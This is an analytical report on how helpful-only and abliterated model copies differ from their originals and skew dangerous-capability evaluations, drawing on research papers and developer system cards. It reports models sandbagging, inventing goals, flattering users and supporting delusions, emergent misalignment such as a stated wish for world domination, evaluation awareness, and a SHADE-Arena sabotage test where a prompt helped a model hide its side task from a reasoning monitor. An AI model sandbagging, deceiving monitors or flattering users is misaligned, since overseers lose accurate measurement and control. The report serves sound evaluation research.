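A helpful-only copy is supposed to differ from its original only in that it no longer refuses. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) tested this in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*. The copies they examined had usually changed in other ways too, and most of those changes would probably lower a copy's score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

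### Side effects in five existing copies

The study covered helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two copies of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The Qwen copies were Jinx-32B, a public helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and a version of Qwen3.5-35B modified by *abliteration*. Abliteration edits a model's weights, without further training, to remove a direction in its internal activity associated with refusing. The ordinary versions of all these models were trained to be helpful, honest and harmless.

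Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 refused some. The other copies complied with almost everything.

To test for sandbagging, the researchers gave each model simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in its instructions. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. The other helpful-only copies sandbagged about as much as their originals or less. In its written reasoning, ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Some of the difference may therefore come from the original's skill at spotting tests, and the gap could be smaller in a more convincing setup.

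Most of the copies also agreed with users too readily. Jinx, abliterated Qwen and the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 supported users' delusions. Training the copies not to refuse harmful requests may also have taught them not to question absurd statements. Most copies still helped with harmful requests despite a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to refuse them, although they could follow other system prompts.

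When a user asked Jinx or helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 about a harmful answer it had just given, the model's reply often expressed regret and disowned the answer as inappropriate. Khursheed and colleagues take this as a sign that the training had changed the models' behaviour only superficially.

Jinx showed the most *emergent misalignment*, which is bad behaviour in areas that the training didn't cover. When asked a short set of open-ended questions, it advised users to do dangerous or criminal things, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally made up instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and most of them expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Abliterated Qwen was somewhat misaligned too, so the problem isn't limited to copies made by training.

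OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further tuning. Fine-tuning it on some harmless datasets raised the score to as much as three times that level. During elicitation, a developer might remove a copy's refusals and then tune it on worked examples, choosing harmless ones to avoid teaching it the test. The second step could amplify misalignment left by the first. The researchers didn't establish whether this happens in other models. In a related experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving wrong information or insecure code, and the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only model.

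The two Qwen copies also show that a model can stop refusing questions and still censor its answers. Alibaba trains Qwen models not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Khursheed and colleagues counted an answer as censored if the model either refused or replied from the party's point of view. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 censored 93.5% of its answers, refusing 21% of the questions and giving slanted replies to 72.5%. The abliterated copy refused none and gave slanted replies to 96.5%. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have judged the edit completely successful. Jinx censored 55% of its answers, nearly always by giving slanted replies, and the Claude copies censored at most 7%.

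### Copies with a known training history

Developers haven't published how they made most of these copies, so the researchers couldn't trace the differences between them to particular training choices. The researchers therefore made their own copies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained each copy on examples of compliance with harmful requests, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, and included mathematics problems to preserve its general ability.

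These copies had many of the same faults. They expressed regret very often, agreed with users too readily, and ignored system prompts that told them to refuse. They were also somewhat misaligned, and generally became more so as training went on. In Haiku the misalignment was mostly subtle. For example, the model often said it wanted greater capabilities.

To test whether fine-tuning of any kind would have caused this, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so the compliance examples seem to have caused the side effects. In a brief experiment with identical prompts, the amount of misalignment also varied with which model had written the compliant answers, though all the answers were harmful.

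A snapshot from before harmlessness training may still withhold some of its ability. In another experiment, the researchers taught base models, which have been through pretraining but haven't yet learned to act as assistants, to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. Some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests, although nobody had deliberately trained them to. Anti-refusal training also often caused more misalignment in base models than in models that already had harmlessness training, so starting earlier doesn't avoid the side effects.

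The most successful remedy was *character training*, which teaches a model a consistent account of what kind of assistant it is. The researchers wrote a constitution for a helpful-only model and added conversations about it to the anti-refusal training. In a second version, they also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

Models trained with either version still complied with nearly all harmful requests. Compared with plain anti-refusal training, both versions reduced misalignment and regret, made the models more likely to obey a system prompt telling them to refuse, and reduced censorship in the Qwen copies. They reduced uncritical agreement much less, and the models still often supported delusions. The researchers also wrote training material specifically to reduce censorship and encourage obeying system prompts, so the improvements in those two areas didn't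 come only from giving the model a coherent character.

Training on synthetic documents produced the most consistent character, but the resulting copies also sandbagged much more than the ordinary models and the researchers' other copies. They reasoned explicitly that doing the arithmetic well would interfere with their assigned goal. When they had no assigned goal, some occasionally invented one, such as being deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge, and then underperformed. A developer that chose this method for its consistency could get a less reliable measure of what the original can do.

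The researchers also checked whether character training had only hidden the misalignment. They had the models comply with harmful requests, then asked them questions designed to reveal power-seeking. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on synthetic documents but stayed much lower than in other helpful-only models. A less formal search for other triggers found nothing consistent. These results are reassuring about the models' general behaviour, but the arithmetic test had already shown that a copy can do well on most measures of character and still underperform on purpose.

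### How each side effect would change a capability score

Khursheed and colleagues measured how the copies behave but did not compare the copies' dangerous capabilities, such as biology or hacking skills, with those of the originals. Their results therefore show which errors to expect in a capability score, but not how large they are.

Leftover refusals lower the score and are easy to notice but hard to correct for. Suppose a copy could solve 60 of 100 tasks but refuses 15, including 12 that it could have solved. It scores 48%. If the evaluator leaves out the refused tasks, the score becomes 48 of 85, or 56%, which is still too low. If the copy could have solved only 3 of the 15, leaving them out would give 57 of 85, or 67%, which is too high. The refused tasks are also likely to include some of the most dangerous ones.

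Sandbagging lowers the score too, and the evaluator may not notice. In an ordinary biology test, nothing in the prompt suggests that a good score would work against the model's goals, so helpful-only Opus 4.5 may well do its best. The risk is greater in long agent tasks, where the model reads files and might find information about its own evaluation or retraining. Copies that invent a goal are a worse problem, because removing such information from the prompt wouldn't stop them from sandbagging. More anti-refusal training is unlikely to help, because it failed to restore abilities that researchers had planted and hidden.

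A copy's uncritical agreement should make little difference on multiple-choice questions, but it could spoil a study in which an expert works with the copy for several days. If the expert misreads an early result and the copy agrees, both may build on the mistake, whereas the original might have objected. The study would then underestimate what an expert could do with the original's full ability. The effect would probably be larger for a novice, who is less likely to catch the mistake. But agreement could raise the score in tests that grade how helpful a reply sounds rather than whether the plan works.

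Regret could also disrupt long tasks, because a copy that expresses regret about its first answer may give a weaker second one or try to talk the user out of continuing. The study elicited regret by asking the models about their answers, so it doesn't show how often this would happen when a user moves on to the next step without asking.

The effect of misalignment on a copy's score is harder to predict. A misaligned copy might give bad advice or pursue something other than the task, which would lower its score. It might also take harmful steps that the original wouldn't take, which would raise its score if the test counts those steps as successes. Such a copy is also an unreliable measure of what the original is inclined to do. For example, Jinx's stated wish for world domination is poor evidence about Qwen3-32B, because anti-refusal training alone can produce such answers.

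Most of these effects lower the score. If a helpful-only copy was not trained on material like the test, its score is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what someone could get from the original's weights by bypassing its refusals.

### Ability before and after

The copy may also have become less capable. Several groups have given models the same tests of general ability before and after removing refusals. Zhao and Dong (2025), who made Jinx, published scores in *Jinx* for the same 32-billion-parameter copy whose behaviour Khursheed and colleagues examined. The table gives percentages for five of their Qwen3 pairs, with the original first. The columns show refusals of 100 harmful requests, then accuracy in following precise instructions, answering graduate-level science questions and solving mathematics problems.

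| Model size (parameters) | Refusals | Instructions | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 89 → 0 | 70.9 → 70.0 | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |
| 30 billion | 94 → 0 | 73.5 → 69.8 | 66.6 → 67.2 | 91.4 → 87.9 |
| 14 billion | 86 → 0 | 73.2 → 69.9 | 60.3 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 81.3 |
| 8 billion | 84 → 0 | 71.1 → 68.6 | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |
| 4 billion | 87 → 1 | 70.8 → 65.5 | 52.1 → 49.1 | 74.6 → 61.7 |

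Zhao and Dong call this a minor loss of general ability. That description is fair for instruction-following and some of the science scores, but less so for mathematics, where the two smallest models lost 12 and 13 points. The mathematics test had only 64 problems, with four attempts at each, so the 14-billion-parameter model's loss amounts to one fewer correct attempt out of 256, and the 32-billion-parameter model's to 18 fewer. Even so, 14 of the 15 ability scores fell.

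Removing refusals seems to harm a model's knowledge less than its ability to reason through problems. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), removing the refusal direction from six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters changed accuracy on a thousand MMLU questions by at most 2.1 points. Removing a random direction instead, as a control, changed the scores about as little. But the models could write only four tokens per answer, so the test couldn't detect damage to longer reasoning.

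Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested the same Llama models in two ways and got quite different results. They measured knowledge related to biological weapons with four-option multiple-choice questions, taking the letter to which each model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Removing refusals barely changed these scores, whether by fine-tuning or by editing the weights. They also asked a hundred harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the written answers. On these questions, the fine-tuned copies usually scored 10 to 30 points below their originals, while the edited copies scored about the same as theirs. An evaluator who relied on the multiple-choice scores would have missed the damage from fine-tuning.

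Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered answer quality, so the examples' harmful content can't fully explain the loss. The loss was smaller in larger models. The smaller Jinx models' losses in mathematics fit this pattern, as does the drop in accuracy that Bowen and colleagues saw in the smallest Llama models they tuned. Frontier models may therefore lose less, though none of these groups tested one.

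The damage also depends on how the developer removes the refusals. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tried several public editing tools and found that the change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 (from about 71% to 52%), depending on the tool and the model. Two of the tools lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average across three models.

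A larger comparison, Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), found smaller losses. Young tested 42 edited versions of ten models (4 to 32 billion parameters) on knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. The average change for each version ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and differences of one or two points on a single test were within the noise. The versions varied far more in how often they still refused harmful prompts, from under 1% of the time to about 90%.

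Removing refusals more thoroughly sometimes seriously harmed a model's abilities. In one Gemma model, a corrected edit reduced refusals by a further 20 points but left the model's average score 21.4 points below the original's, and its score on one programming test 53 points below. But some copies published by other people refused less than Young's and kept their average ability scores within a point of their originals', so removing more refusals doesn't have to reduce ability further. A quick check that compares only the first token of the models' answers to harmless prompts didn't predict the loss, so a developer has to run the actual ability tests.

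Young tested the models with reasoning switched off, but results are less encouraging for models that reason at length. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared four reasoning models before and after removing the refusal direction, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning tasks. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original's score. Some edited models also more often failed to finish their reasoning. With one version of the edit, gpt-oss-20b left 40% of its reasoning incomplete, compared with 2% before, sometimes because it looped or produced gibberish. A different version of the edit left only 4% incomplete.

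Long tasks may magnify a small loss in capability. Suppose a task has 30 steps, any error ruins it, and the original model gets each step right 99% of the time. It would complete the task 74% of the time. If removing refusals lowers the success rate per step to 98%, the model would complete the task only 55% of the time. A short test could easily miss a difference of one point per step. Models that can notice and correct their errors would lose less, but removing refusals might also have damaged those abilities.

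Much less evidence exists about dangerous tasks themselves, mainly because the original refuses them. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the copy's performance on dangerous questions by multiplying its accuracy on mild questions by the share of openly dangerous questions it answers. A copy with 80% accuracy that complies with 90% of dangerous requests would score 72%. They acknowledge that this estimate could be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at mild ones. It also doesn't measure the quality of the copy's written answers, where their own test found most of the damage.

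Another way to get a fair baseline is to train a model to refuse questions on a harmless subject where its accuracy is already known. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with biology and mathematics questions in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Fine-tuning that undid the refusals largely preserved accuracy, while some other ways of getting past them reduced it sharply. This design measures the loss of accuracy directly, but refusals added this way, like planted locks, may be easier to undo without damaging the model than a developer's own.

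Young also cites an experiment that scored a model on security tasks before and after an edit to remove its refusals. The edited model complied with 47% of unsafe requests, up from 10%, but its task score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The original may have already shown nearly all it could do, or the edit may have damaged the model's abilities enough to roughly cancel out the gain from fewer refusals. We can't tell which from these two scores, but comparing both versions on harmless programming tasks of similar difficulty would help.

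## What developers' reports show about the copies they test

When a company releases a large model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. These cards provide most of the public evidence about tuned copies of closed models, whose weights stay inside the company. A card may give a helpful-only copy's score on a dangerous task, but it seldom gives the original's score on a comparable task, so readers usually can't tell how much the tuning changed the result.

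Even reports of this kind are scarce. For example, the Future of Life Institute did not list Google DeepMind among the developers that report helpful-only variants, so it is unclear how much refusals lowered DeepMind's published scores. Anthropic's 2026 cards give enough detail to tell which copy was used in each test.

### An earlier copy of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 defines two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

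For most of the openly harmful tests, Anthropic used a helpful-only copy from an earlier point in training. Experts used this copy to plan attacks, teams used it in trials of how much a model helps, and Anthropic ran the automated CB-1 tests on it. The automated CB-2 tests don't provoke refusals, so Anthropic ran those on the final model. Unlike the released model, the copy had missed the last part of training and had lost its refusals.

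Anthropic states in a footnote that it "did not directly compare performance" between the copy and the final model, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar". That may well be right, but snapshots of one model can differ a lot. Epoch AI, a research group, combined several hacking tests into one index and scored two versions of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger than an early internal one, so testing only the early version would have led to a serious underestimate.

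Companies probably test early copies because trials with human experts take time to arrange and grade, and waiting for the final weights would delay the release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 already included the heading "evaluation integrity under time pressure" among the conclusions behind the release decision.

One of Mythos 5's scores shows how hard it is to interpret a result from such a copy. On a long virology task, the copy scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while the older Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skip small steps the grading scheme credits, rather than to a real loss of ability. This is plausible, but a copy might also skip steps because its tuning damaged it or because it had missed some late training on long tasks. Comparing the copy's answers with the final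 model's on harmless laboratory protocols would show whether the final model skips steps too.

### Where a mistake about the copy would matter

An error in that score would not have changed Anthropic's decision about CB-1. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities unless it has compelling evidence otherwise, so the model gets the corresponding safeguards whether the copy scores 0.77 or 0.87.

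For CB-2, however, Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. An underestimate of the model's capabilities could therefore have affected the outcome. The evidence for and against this conclusion also came largely from different versions of the model.

Anthropic names three main pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 might have CB-2 capabilities. Two came from harmless tasks, for which Anthropic says it used the final model. In one, the model predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly. In the other, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the teams'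 plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The third was praise from the experts who had used the helpful-only copy to plan attacks.

Anthropic cites weak ideas and poor strategic judgement as evidence against CB-2. Reviewers found that the model rarely proposed anything new, gave overoptimistic timelines, and carried out plans containing flaws it had noticed. They saw these weaknesses mostly in the helpful-only copy, although the lack of new ideas also showed up in the rice exercise. If the tuning made the copy worse at challenging its users, some of the evidence against CB-2 applies to the copy but not to Mythos 5.

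Anthropic argues that the copy's behaviour matters less because several of the most important tests used harmless tasks, where the final model had no reason to hold back. Using the final model on these tasks is a good answer to worries about refusal, but the tasks are only substitutes for dangerous ones. Protecting rice from a fungus calls for many of the skills involved in designing a pathogen, but perhaps not all of them, and Anthropic can't check the result against a real weapons project. It is also somewhat unclear which weights the teams used, because elsewhere in the card Anthropic writes that participants in its human-run tests "generally" used the earlier helpful-only copy, and it includes the rice exercise among those tests.

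### Weaknesses that may belong to the copy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, follows much the same practice. In the summary of its risk findings, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. The first statement may be left over from a draft, but someone who read only the summary would attribute those scores to the released model.

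The experts rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than its predecessor. Biologists who had tested both models rated the new one equal or lower, and one of the three chemists gave it 0 out of 4 for usefulness. But Mythos 5.1 led on most of Anthropic's harmless life-science benchmarks. The model may have improved at ordinary biology without becoming more useful for weapons. The experts may also have used a copy that lagged behind the final model, or there may have been too few experts to detect an improvement.

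Anthropic suggests that the faults experts found may be partly due to the copy they tested. Their main complaints were that the model presented optimistic plans, reassured users about real obstacles until challenged, gave guesses as if they were calculated figures, and rarely had a new idea. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the final model too, but says they "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only copy. It says it is working on remedies.

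That remark comes at the end of a long paragraph but deserves more weight, because the faults it describes are nearly the same as Anthropic's stated reasons for ruling out CB-2, which are weak ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration, and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Khursheed and colleagues found that most of the helpful-only copies they examined agreed with users too readily, which is an independent reason to suspect that the tuning may be responsible. A state or company that obtained the original weights might get more critical research help than the experts did.

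Anthropic's own science fellows, however, who also tried to design a weapon with the model, reported that it challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. The faults may therefore depend on the user as much as on the tuning. Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5, which reduces the harm that a mistaken judgement could do through the public product, but not the harm it could do if the weights were stolen. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

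A developer can also discount a high score from a helpful-only copy. On a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, the helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models already score near the maximum on the test and its targets were simulated. This objection concerns translational validity and would apply equally to a test of the final model.

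### How far apart two scores have to be

Readers need to know how much scores vary for other reasons to judge whether a copy is "broadly similar" to its original. The table gives some idea of this variation, using automated CB-1 results from Anthropic's cards for three models released between June and September 2026.

| Test | Level Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
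| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images, old set-up | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.59 | – |
| Virology questions with images, new set-up | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Getting past DNA suppliers' screening, pathogens out of 10 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

On the virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored three points higher than Mythos 5 in the old set-up and four points lower in the new one. Anthropic had updated the test to support newer models' settings for reasoning and effort, and it doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, which is probably right. But if a change of software can move a score by four points, a difference of that size between a copy and its original would be hard to detect from published results.

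In the bottom row, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored much lower than Opus 5, though Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field. During this test, the helpful-only copy of Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned that it shouldn't try too hard to evade the screening, so sandbagging seems at first to explain the low score.

The scores on individual criteria make that unlikely. Anthropic grades each design on five criteria, and all the models got full marks on the two that cover ease of synthesis and evasion of screening. They differed on the three that measure whether the pieces of DNA would assemble into something that works. Trying harder to evade screening tends to make assembly worse, so a copy that held back on evasion should have done better on those three. Anthropic also distrusts the grading, which can reject workable designs and pass unworkable ones, and plans to drop the test.

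Another difference is how Anthropic chose the scores. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran the automated tests on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's ceiling. This is a sensible precaution because one version may do well on a test that another refuses or does badly on. It also biases the result upward. Suppose four snapshots have the same true ability of 50, and chance moves each score by about 3 points in either direction. The highest of the four scores will average about 53. The highest scores on different tests may also come from different snapshots, so the combined results may not match any single model.

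More frustratingly, the cards leave out a comparison between versions that the testing method already produces. Anthropic had scores for the helpful-only version and other snapshots of Opus 5 on the same tests, including the protein and RNA tasks that don't provoke refusals, but reported only the maximum. Publishing all the scores would have shown how far apart the versions were, with almost no extra work.

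### One set of weights in two products

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. A difference between their scores therefore can't come from fine-tuning that added or damaged capabilities, or from testing different snapshots. In Fable, separate classifiers detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and can block a request or pass it to a weaker model. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users.

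The helpful-only copy differs from both, which makes three versions to keep apart:

| Version tested | Weights | Can the model itself refuse? | What its score mainly estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, safeguards on | Released | Yes | What ordinary users get |
| Mythos, safeguards off | Released | Yes | What the weights do when no classifier intervenes |
| Helpful-only copy | Different, often earlier | Rarely | What the weights could do if they never refused |

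How much the safeguards lower a score depends on the test. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a command line, because the cybersecurity safeguards reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points between the newer pair on a set of scientific tasks, with Fable at 74.6% and Mythos at 75.3%, which could easily be chance.

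When Fable passes a request to another model, its score reflects both models' abilities. If the classifiers flag a quarter of the tasks, and the weaker model scores 20 points lower on those, the product scores 5 points lower overall. On hacking tests, where the classifiers flag far more tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to. Fable's hacking score is therefore a fair estimate of what users get, but it provides almost no information about what Fable's own weights can do.

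It also means attackers may be dealing with the weaker model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 pair ran on the fallback model. When Anthropic tested behaviour with the fallbacks switched on, several of Fable 5.1's scores were slightly worse because the models that take over, though less capable of giving dangerous help, are also somewhat less well behaved.

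Anthropic continued this arrangement with its newest pair of models, released in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's product page gives the hacking and protein-design scores for Mythos 5.2 and labels the matching scores for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". This labelling is an improvement because readers can see that the scores are for the weights and not the public product.

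The refusals that Anthropic trained into the weights remain when the classifiers are switched off, so Mythos can't replace the helpful-only copy on openly harmful tasks. It is most useful for tasks that trigger the classifiers but not the model's trained refusals, such as much ordinary security work.

The tools around a model also affect its score. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's exercises with teams of scientists using Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had serious trouble with the software, which Anthropic doesn't necessarily attribute to the model. An attacker with better software might get further with the same weights.

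### Copies tuned for a particular task

Tuning a copy on examples of the task seems to be less common than removing refusals. Anthropic did it for Claude 3, years before Mythos 5, and OpenAI did it for gpt-oss. The biology tests in the Mythos 5 card use the helpful-only copy, and Anthropic describes no tuning on worked answers for them. It did try such tuning for a different ability, doing something harmful without being noticed.

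The test, called SHADE-Arena, requires a model to complete a long ordinary task and a harmful side task without being detected by a monitor model. Mythos 5 attempted the side task in nearly every run. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it almost always caught the model, because the side task kept appearing in that reasoning. When the monitor could see only the outputs, Mythos 5 succeeded 14.4% of the time.

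Anthropic then tried two ways of improving the model's stealth while the monitor could still read its reasoning. It fine-tuned a copy on successful sabotage from a different test, which kept the SHADE-Arena tasks out of the training data. It also ran an automated search for a better prompt for the original model. The best prompt told the model to reason in a rigid format that left no room to discuss the side task, and raised the success rate from nearly zero to 9.2%. Fine-tuning helped less, and it made the copy decline the side task more often.

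The tuned copy's results therefore understated what the original weights could do with only a good prompt. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, but the comparison is more informative than most in these cards because Anthropic tested the original and the copy on the same tasks with the same monitor. It could do so because the original attempted the tasks. Fine-tuning may have done worse than the prompt because the fine-tuning examples came from a different test.

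OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is GPT-5.5 with further training. It is an unusual case because OpenAI releases the tuned copy as a product and relies on the original's results to describe it. OpenAI says in the system card that the model's abilities outside biology are comparable to GPT-5.5's, so it doesn't report them separately. In biology, the model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on beneficial tasks, often while writing less. A helpful-only GPT-5.5, like the helpful-only o3, would therefore probably understate what further training could achieve. The claim that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's other abilities stayed the same needs the same kind of evidence as Anthropic's footnote.

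### What reading the transcripts can detect

Anthropic mainly checks whether its copies hold back by reading what they wrote during the tests. For Mythos 5, it had Mythos Preview score 2,440 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging (refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort) and for anything else that looked strange. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only copy's biology tests, and the rest came from AI research and hacking tasks run on the released weights. A researcher then read every transcript that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for strangeness.

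Only nine transcripts did. In six, the helpful-only copy considered refusing and then decided to try properly. In two, it decided not to work too hard at evading DNA screening. In the last, a model declined to use a trick that would have unfairly improved its result. Anthropic concludes that the copy's hesitation probably had little effect, because it usually helped anyway and was open about the limits of its work.

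For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked 500 transcripts from the helpful-only copy's biology tests and 300 from the final model's hacking tests. None scored above 1 for sandbagging. The only strange transcript came from the helpful-only copy, which made a tool-calling error and then produced gibberish. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that the copy occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks. Those cases may have fallen outside the sample or received low scores from the grader, but either way the check missed behavior that Anthropic knew about.

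Finding nothing in 500 transcripts limits how common the problem can be. If the grader never misses a case, the true rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, which could hardly affect a score. If the grader notices only one case in five, the limit rises to about 3%. And if the copy underperforms in a way that leaves no trace in its text, it could do so in every transcript and the grader would still find nothing. Anthropic could estimate how much its grader misses by adding transcripts from models it had told or trained to underperform. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' contest did badly when it relied on reading transcripts and probing the models.

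Models may also notice that they are being tested without writing it down. Anthropic examined transcripts from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one transcript, the model spent many simulated months giving emotional support to a user. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's output repeatedly described it as a graded exercise, long before the model mentioned that possibility in its written reasoning. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

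The share of such cases seems to be growing. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, 43% of transcripts showed strong internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audit didn't test dangerous capabilities, so the 43% isn't a rate of sandbagging. Awareness can also make a copy more helpful. On one of the biology tests, the helpful-only copy of Mythos 5 justified helping partly on the grounds that it was probably in an evaluation.

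Reading transcripts can reveal at most whether a copy held back. It can't reveal whether the copy has lost some of its ability or comes from a snapshot that missed the last month of training, because its honest attempts would look like any other model's. Detecting those problems requires giving the copy and the final model the same tasks. Anthropic has done this for behaviour, running about 1,450 simulated investigations each on Mythos 5 and its helpful-only copy. It found few significant differences in misaligned behaviour. The largest were in the copy's apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views, since it often said that helping with something harmful would be wrong and then helped.

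A similar comparison of capability would have required fairly little extra testing. The final Mythos 5 made eight attempts at each of the RNA and virus-shell tasks, neither of which provokes refusals. Running the helpful-only copy eight times on each task would have tested the footnote's expectation by measurement, at least for biological modelling. Variation between attempts would have hidden small differences. The copy could also have matched the final model on both tasks but still held back on openly harmful ones, where reading its transcripts remains useful.

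## Tuning a copy as an attacker would

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train them further. Casper and colleagues point out that people can modify such a model arbitrarily, use it without oversight and spread it irreversibly. Before releasing weights, a developer therefore needs to know what other people could train the model to do. For this purpose, the copy's score should include any capability an attacker could teach the model, such as knowledge of virology.

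The main example is a study of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI published it alongside the models in August 2025, and it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Wallace and colleagues tuned the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion parameters.

### The attacker and the training

OpenAI assumes the attacker is a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget, which is large for a model of this size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, estimates the cost at $4.2–8.4 million at cloud prices. An attacker near the top of the assumed budget range could therefore buy about as much computing as OpenAI used in the original run, and would mainly lack the data and know-how. OpenAI left cost estimates for later work, so it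 isn't clear how much of this budget its own tuning runs used.

After training the model to stop refusing, OpenAI trained separate copies for biology and for hacking. It trained the biology copy on expert biology material and on using a web browser while reasoning. It trained the hacking copy on 264 capture-the-flag exercises at a command line, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

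The researchers wanted to know whether a tuned gpt-oss would reach OpenAI's High capability level, and whether it would be more dangerous than existing open-weight models. For the first question, they compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for hacking, because the ordinary version refused only 0.7% of the time there. For the second question, they compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they did not tune.

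### What each stage added

The table gives the biology scores, in per cent, that Wallace and colleagues report. The long-form questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat. The tacit knowledge questions are multiple-choice and cover what people usually learn only by working in the field. The questions in ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are both about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, but the procedures in TroubleshootingBench are not available online.

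| Version | Long-form questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released gpt-oss | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
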